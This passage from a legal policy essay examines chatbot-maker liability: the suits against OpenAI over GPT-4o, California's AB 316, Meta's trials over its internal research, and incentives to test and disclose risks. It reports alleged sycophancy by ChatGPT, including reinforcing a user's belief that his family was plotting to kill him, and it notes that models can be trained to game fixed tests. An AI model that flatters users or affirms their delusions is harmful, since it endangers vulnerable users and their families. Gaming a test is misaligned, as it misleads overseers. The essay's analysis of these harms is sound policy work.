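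The school was accused only of failing to keep a killer out. Courts more readily hold defendants liable when their own carelessness makes a crime more likely. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a construction company left a bulldozer unlocked overnight. Some young men who had been drinking started it, couldn't stop it, and abandoned it still running. It went through a house. The court held the company liable because the danger of someone meddling with the bulldozer was a reason to lock it.

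Adams's estate will want to compare OpenAI to the construction company. According to Daily Journal, ChatGPT allegedly reinforced Soelberg's belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. If it told a frightened man that his mother was part of such a plot, one danger was that he would attack her. The estate's argument would be weaker if the logs contained only general flattery.

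When Judge Seeborg refused to pause the separate suit by Soelberg's estate, he noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the defendant knew about, and that these might differ for suicide and for violence against others. A jury could therefore find that OpenAI should have expected suicides but not killings.

OpenAI can also ask jurors to assign most of the fault to Soelberg. Proposition 51 would then reduce what OpenAI owes for noneconomic losses, even if the killing didn't break the chain of causation.

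### What AB 316 changes

A chatbot maker might also try to blame the chatbot. Air Canada did this after its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars.

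California has since ruled out that defense by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that it knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument.

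Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. That September, legislators added a clause to prevent this. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim.

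OpenAI therefore can't argue that GPT-4o, rather than the company, encouraged a user's delusion. It can still argue that nobody could have predicted GPT-4o's reply, though the two arguments may sound similar to a jury. Research on sycophancy makes the second argument harder to win, because a reply that fits a documented tendency is easier to predict.

The law came into force after most of these injuries, so OpenAI may dispute whether it applies to them. That dispute might not matter much in the Raine case, because OpenAI blames Adam's use of ChatGPT in its answer, rather than arguing that the chatbot acted independently.

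## Does liability discourage companies from studying and disclosing risks?

Much of the best evidence against OpenAI comes from its own publications. OpenAI described users bonding with GPT-4o in its August 2024 system card, admitted in posts the following spring that the model flattered people, and estimated in October 2025 how many users were in crisis. If the company had studied and published less, the families would have weaker cases. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warns that companies may study harm to users less openly if their studies become legal liabilities.

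### Immunity for ignorance

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (1997) argued that liability discourages chemical manufacturers from studying whether their products are toxic. At the time, no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce, and she thought the law was partly to blame. A worker who blames a solvent for his cancer needs scientific studies to show that the solvent can cause it. The manufacturer knows what is in the solvent and can study it most cheaply. If it does no research, probably nobody will, and the worker can't prove his case.

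Wagner called this "immunity for ignorance" and also described a "penalty for knowledge". The state-of-the-art defense may protect a manufacturer that tests thoroughly, but not every state recognizes it, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. Even in a state that recognizes the defense, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short, in which case the company has paid for research that is used as evidence against it.

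The argument is weaker for chatbots than for solvents. Wagner wrote about illnesses that appear decades after exposure, and she thought consumers could prove immediate harms more easily. A chatbot's reply appears at once, and the user usually has a copy. Outsiders can also test the model themselves, as Moore's team did with ten messages, so OpenAI can't hide its model's sycophancy by declining to measure it.

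But only OpenAI has all its users' conversations, so liability is more likely to discourage studies of users than tests of models. That would be unfortunate, since the lack of user studies is the biggest gap in the evidence on causation.

### When testing is worth the money

Suppose a chatbot maker thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new memory feature makes delusions worse, in which case the feature would cause $100 million of harm. A test that would settle the question costs $1 million, and a complete fix costs $10 million. The company would need the fix one time in five, so testing, plus the fix if needed, would cost it $3 million on average. This would prevent an average of $20 million in harm, so testing is worthwhile for society.

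If the company is liable only for dangers it actually knows about, not testing costs it nothing, and a company that cares only about money won't test. If courts also hold it responsible for what a test would have shown, not testing has an expected cost of $20 million multiplied by the chance that it is found liable. At a 15 percent chance, that is $3 million, and at any higher chance testing is cheaper.

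But fixes are often incomplete. Suppose this one would leave $30 million of harm, and the company's own test results would make it certain to pay for that harm. Testing now costs $9 million on average, because the company has a one-in-five chance of paying the extra $30 million. It will test only if it thinks its chance of being liable without testing is more than 45 percent.

| Rule and fix | Average cost of testing | Average cost of not testing | When testing is cheaper |
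|---|---|---|---|
| Only actual knowledge counts; the fix is complete | $3 million | Nothing | Never |
| Courts impute knowledge; the fix is complete | $3 million | $20 million × chance of liability | Above 15% |
| Courts impute knowledge; the fix leaves $30 million of harm, and the company is sure to pay for it | $9 million | $20 million × chance of liability | Above 45% |
| The same fix, but testing doesn't make the company likelier to pay for the remaining harm | $3 million + $6 million × chance of liability | $20 million × chance of liability | Above about 21% |

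The last row shows that most of the increase comes from the penalty for knowledge. The remaining harm is the same in both cases, but the threshold falls from 45 percent to about 21 percent if the test results don't make the company more likely to lose.

A 45 percent chance of liability is high, because some victims never sue and others can't prove causation or settle for little. But companies also have other reasons to test, such as keeping their customers and avoiding regulation, which the example leaves out.

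### Making ignorance expensive

Courts can weaken a company's incentive to stay ignorant by treating it as if it had run the tests, as the Fifth Circuit did with asbestos in *Borel*. Wagner cites two California appeals decisions from the 1980s that took a similar approach. One counted long-term animal studies as part of the state of the art for a medical device, and the other counted following up complaints of toxic shock syndrome from tampons.

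In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about breast implants, a California appeals court refused to hold a manufacturer liable for failing to run long-term tests when nobody knew what the tests would have shown. The chatbot plaintiffs may be able to overcome this obstacle by asking Judge Schulman for access to the old versions of GPT-4o, if OpenAI still has them, and having an expert run the tests that the company skipped.

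Under strict liability with no knowledge defense, a company would pay whether or not it had tested for a risk, so ignorance wouldn't protect it. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1992 that this rule would lead companies to learn as much about their risks as they should. Wagner objected that the rule works only if victims can get evidence on causation from a source other than the company's testing.

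Other law professors want courts to order the research. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) proposed treating a failure to test as a public nuisance, so that nobody would have to prove an injury first. Alexandra Lahav has proposed a "knowledge remedy" that would require companies to produce or pay for missing research. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* calls Lahav's proposal "mostly an ignorance ruse" and points out that a single study of a population rarely proves causation. That objection would also apply to a court-ordered study of ChatGPT users, although one good study would be better than none.

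### Meta's research in court

Juries found against Meta on two consecutive days in March 2026, after trials that relied heavily on the company's own research. On March 24, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

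The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*). Half of the award was compensation, and the jury found Meta 70 percent responsible (EMARKETER's *Meta, YouTube negligence verdict challenges platform design models*). Her case was part of the coordinated proceeding in which Judge Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims, so the verdict shows that a plaintiff can win there on negligence alone. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and Meta appealed in July (AP, 2026).

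In August the New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million (Chabba (2026), in *US*). His findings show how a plaintiff can use internal research to prove that a company knew of a risk. A 2018 report described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". A 2020 presentation drew on neuroscience and nearly 80 of Meta's own product studies to explain why teenagers were "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward. According to a 2019 document on inappropriate contact with children, 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.

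Researchers' remarks about priorities can look terrible at a trial. In one exchange, a researcher said it was a judgment call whether the group of people spending more than 30 hours a week on Instagram was big enough to justify a response. *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, published by Tech Policy Press, says it is hard to understand how anyone could ask that about a million people. But a large company has to decide which problems to work on first, and staff who expect a jury to read their messages may stop discussing such decisions in writing.

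That same month, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of that depends on whether Meta's competitors accept similar obligations. EPIC, a privacy group, says the states had relied heavily on Meta's internal research and communications. In *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, Axios's Olson (2026) counts $42 billion in recent penalties and settlements, but $25 billion of that was for misleading users about privacy and was unrelated to research on teenagers.

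The states' main complaint was that Meta's public statements contradicted its researchers' findings. Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., accused the company of lying about safety even though "its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful" (quoted by News From The States). A company that published such findings and acted on them would face much less legal risk, but a company could also avoid contradicting its research by not doing any.

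Publishing figures doesn't adequately disclose a risk if they measure something else. Meta regularly reports how common rule-breaking posts are on its platforms. The New Mexico judge found that these reports were hard to reach from its website and apps, and that they didn't adequately disclose the risks to young users. An expert witness had testified that the reports measured how well Meta followed its own procedures for detecting problems, not how often teenagers encountered those problems.

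Research can also help the defense. Before the trial that led to the settlement, Meta said it had "conducted in-depth research to understand the issues that matter most" (Ortutay, 2026, *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet*).

### Did Meta cut back its research?

Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, said the company's researchers had once worked with relative freedom but apparently no longer did, according to Tech Defused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*. Meta began restricting them after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies to the press in 2021.

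School districts suing Meta have alleged that it stopped an inconvenient study even earlier. In 2020 the company asked some people to stop using Facebook for a week, and they reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project, and says the study's method was flawed.

The most direct evidence that fear of lawsuits influenced Meta's research comes from a case in Washington, D.C. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand over messages in which its lawyers had allegedly advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers. Communications with lawyers are usually confidential, but she applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that anyone had deleted findings.

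If the allegation is true, liability discouraged candor at Meta. It's harder to say that liability stopped the research. Haugen's leak embarrassed the company long before any jury verdict, and bad publicity alone might have made executives more cautious. The New Mexico judgment also cites internal presentations on teenagers from August 2022 and June 2023, so some of the research continued.

### Sycophancy reporting since the suits began

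AI companies published more about sycophancy in the second half of 2025 than they had before. OpenAI reported sycophancy scores for GPT-5 on August 7, 19 days before the Raines sued. The day after the lawsuit, OpenAI and Anthropic released tests of each other's models. Anthropic found that nearly all of the models had some trouble with sycophancy.

Both companies had done that work before the suit. OpenAI's October post is better evidence that liability didn't stop it from disclosing risks, because the company was already defending itself against the Raines when it published its estimates of how many users were in crisis. OpenAI also said it would routinely test new models for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies other than suicide. That December it offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health.

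Nobody seems to have counted such reports systematically, but there is no clear sign that they have declined since the suits began. Embarrassment over the April 2025 update probably contributed more to the growth than legal advice did.

Much of what OpenAI published also made its newer models look good. A report that GPT-5 gives fewer bad replies than GPT-4o helps sell GPT-5, even if plaintiffs can use the comparison against GPT-4o. A study of whether heavy users become ill would bring less commercial benefit and more legal risk. OpenAI's trial with Fang's team, which linked heavy use to loneliness, came out five months before the first suit against the company over a user's death. It would be more worrying if OpenAI published no comparable research while the suits are pending than if it published few sycophancy scores.

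### Protecting later safety fixes

A company may hesitate to fix a product if a plaintiff can present the fix as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore bars evidence of safety measures taken after an injury when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The plaintiff can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was possible if the defendant disputes that.

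*Ault v. International Harvester* established that California's version, section 1151 of the Evidence Code, doesn't cover strict liability. After his off-road vehicle fell into a canyon, the plaintiff blamed its aluminum gearbox and wanted the jury to know that the manufacturer had later switched to iron. The court allowed this evidence because it thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous part in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement from a jury.

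This difference could matter in the Soelberg suits. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself. If GPT-5 counts as a later safety measure, his estate can't use it in federal court to prove that GPT-4o was defective. His mother's estate, suing in San Francisco, can use it for a strict liability claim. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, her estate loses that advantage because section 1151 applies to the remaining claims.

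OpenAI began suggesting breaks in long sessions on August 4, the day before the deaths. Neither rule excludes evidence of that change in the Soelberg cases, because both cover only measures taken after the injury.

Defendants prefer the federal rule, Rule 407, and plaintiffs prefer *Ault*, but neither gives research much protection. Several federal appeals courts have held that Rule 407 excludes evidence of a repair but not of the investigation that led to it, so a jury could still read the study that prompted a company to change its model.

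### A privilege for self-criticism

Some companies have asked courts to protect their studies from disclosure under what lawyers call the privilege for self-critical analysis. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge refused to let a dead patient's family see the minutes of staff meetings about his care, reasoning that doctors wouldn't criticize one another honestly if their words might be used in court.

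Courts have become reluctant to apply the self-critical analysis privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to extend it to routine safety reviews because companies already have good reasons to carry them out, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), a California appeals court rejected the privilege because the state's Evidence Code allows only the legislature to create one.

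Companies and their defense lawyers are the main supporters of the self-critical analysis privilege. If it covered internal sycophancy tests, staff could write more freely, but the families suing OpenAI would lose much of their best evidence of what the company knew. It would also give a company that ignored a danger it had found the same protection as one that acted.

Companies can try to get similar protection by running sensitive research through their lawyers. Attorney-client privilege covers requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts, and the ruling against Meta in Washington shows that a judge may set it aside.

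### Aviation and medicine

Aviation and medicine offer more limited protections in exchange for information. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation. It removes the names and shares what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it promptly can usually avoid a penalty.

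This doesn't protect an airline from damages suits by the families of crash victims. The families can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report as evidence, but they can generally use the facts its investigators gathered.

In medicine, a 2005 federal law makes a hospital's reports to a recognized patient safety organization confidential and keeps them out of most lawsuits. The patient's medical records remain available. Hospitals and doctors support such protection because it lets staff discuss errors, but it also makes it harder for an injured patient to learn what those discussions concluded.

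A similar system for chatbots could let engineers report dangerous conversations to an independent body, which would remove the names and warn other companies. Families would lose relatively little from keeping these reports secret if they still had access to the chat logs and earlier test results. The public would lose more than it does with crash reports, because crashes are public, whereas outsiders may never hear about a user who became delusional. The system would therefore need to publish at least the number and type of incidents.

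### Safe harbors

"Safe harbor" can mean protection for outside researchers or for the company. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed the first kind. They were concerned that companies can suspend a researcher's account, or sue, over tests that look like misuse. They asked AI companies to promise not to do this to researchers acting in good faith, and hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. Such promises would make it harder for a company to stay ignorant, because outsiders could find risks it had chosen not to look for. A drawback is that some people who claim to be researchers are looking for ways to misuse a model.

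The second kind protects companies from lawsuits by injured people. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to give AI developers immunity from some lawsuits if they published information about how their models work and how well they perform. It covered tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, so it wouldn't have applied to Adam Raine's chats. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, was backed by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes oversight by private bodies. The original version would have given developers a defense against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models.

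In the invented example, immunity for the harm left after a fix would lower the threshold for testing from 45 percent back to 15 percent, but the victims of that $30 million of harm would receive nothing. A legislature could instead bar only punitive damages against a company that had tested, published the results and acted on them. Victims would still recover their losses, though the incentive to test would be weaker than under immunity.

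### Mandatory disclosure

If the law requires every company to test and publish, none gains a legal advantage by staying ignorant. Wagner (2004) warned that laws can create "perverse incentives for ignorance" when they don't require companies to assess the harm they may cause but add regulation for those that do. A law that requires companies to publish existing research could have the same effect, unless it also requires them to do the research.

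California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and to report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

The law does little about sycophancy because it mainly concerns catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Separate suicides would not meet that definition, however many there were. A legislature could extend the same approach by requiring companies to test their chatbots in long conversations with simulated delusional and suicidal users and report the results in a standard form. OpenAI already does some testing of this kind,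 so the requirement would add only modestly to its work. Smaller companies would find it harder to comply, and any company could train its model to do well on a fixed test.

Meta's settlement relies more on inspection than publication. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents for five years. The auditor can report concerns to the states, but the public probably won't see the audit reports. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, considers this a weakness, according to Bansal and Hendrix. Meta will also share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation (IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*). A similar arrangement for chatbots could let outside researchers study users' health without waiting for OpenAI to do it. But people in the middle of a delusion may be unlikely to consent,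 or unable to consent meaningfully.

Starting in July 2027, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine's chats alone would have added more than 100 referrals to that total, but the total wouldn't show what else the chatbot had told him.
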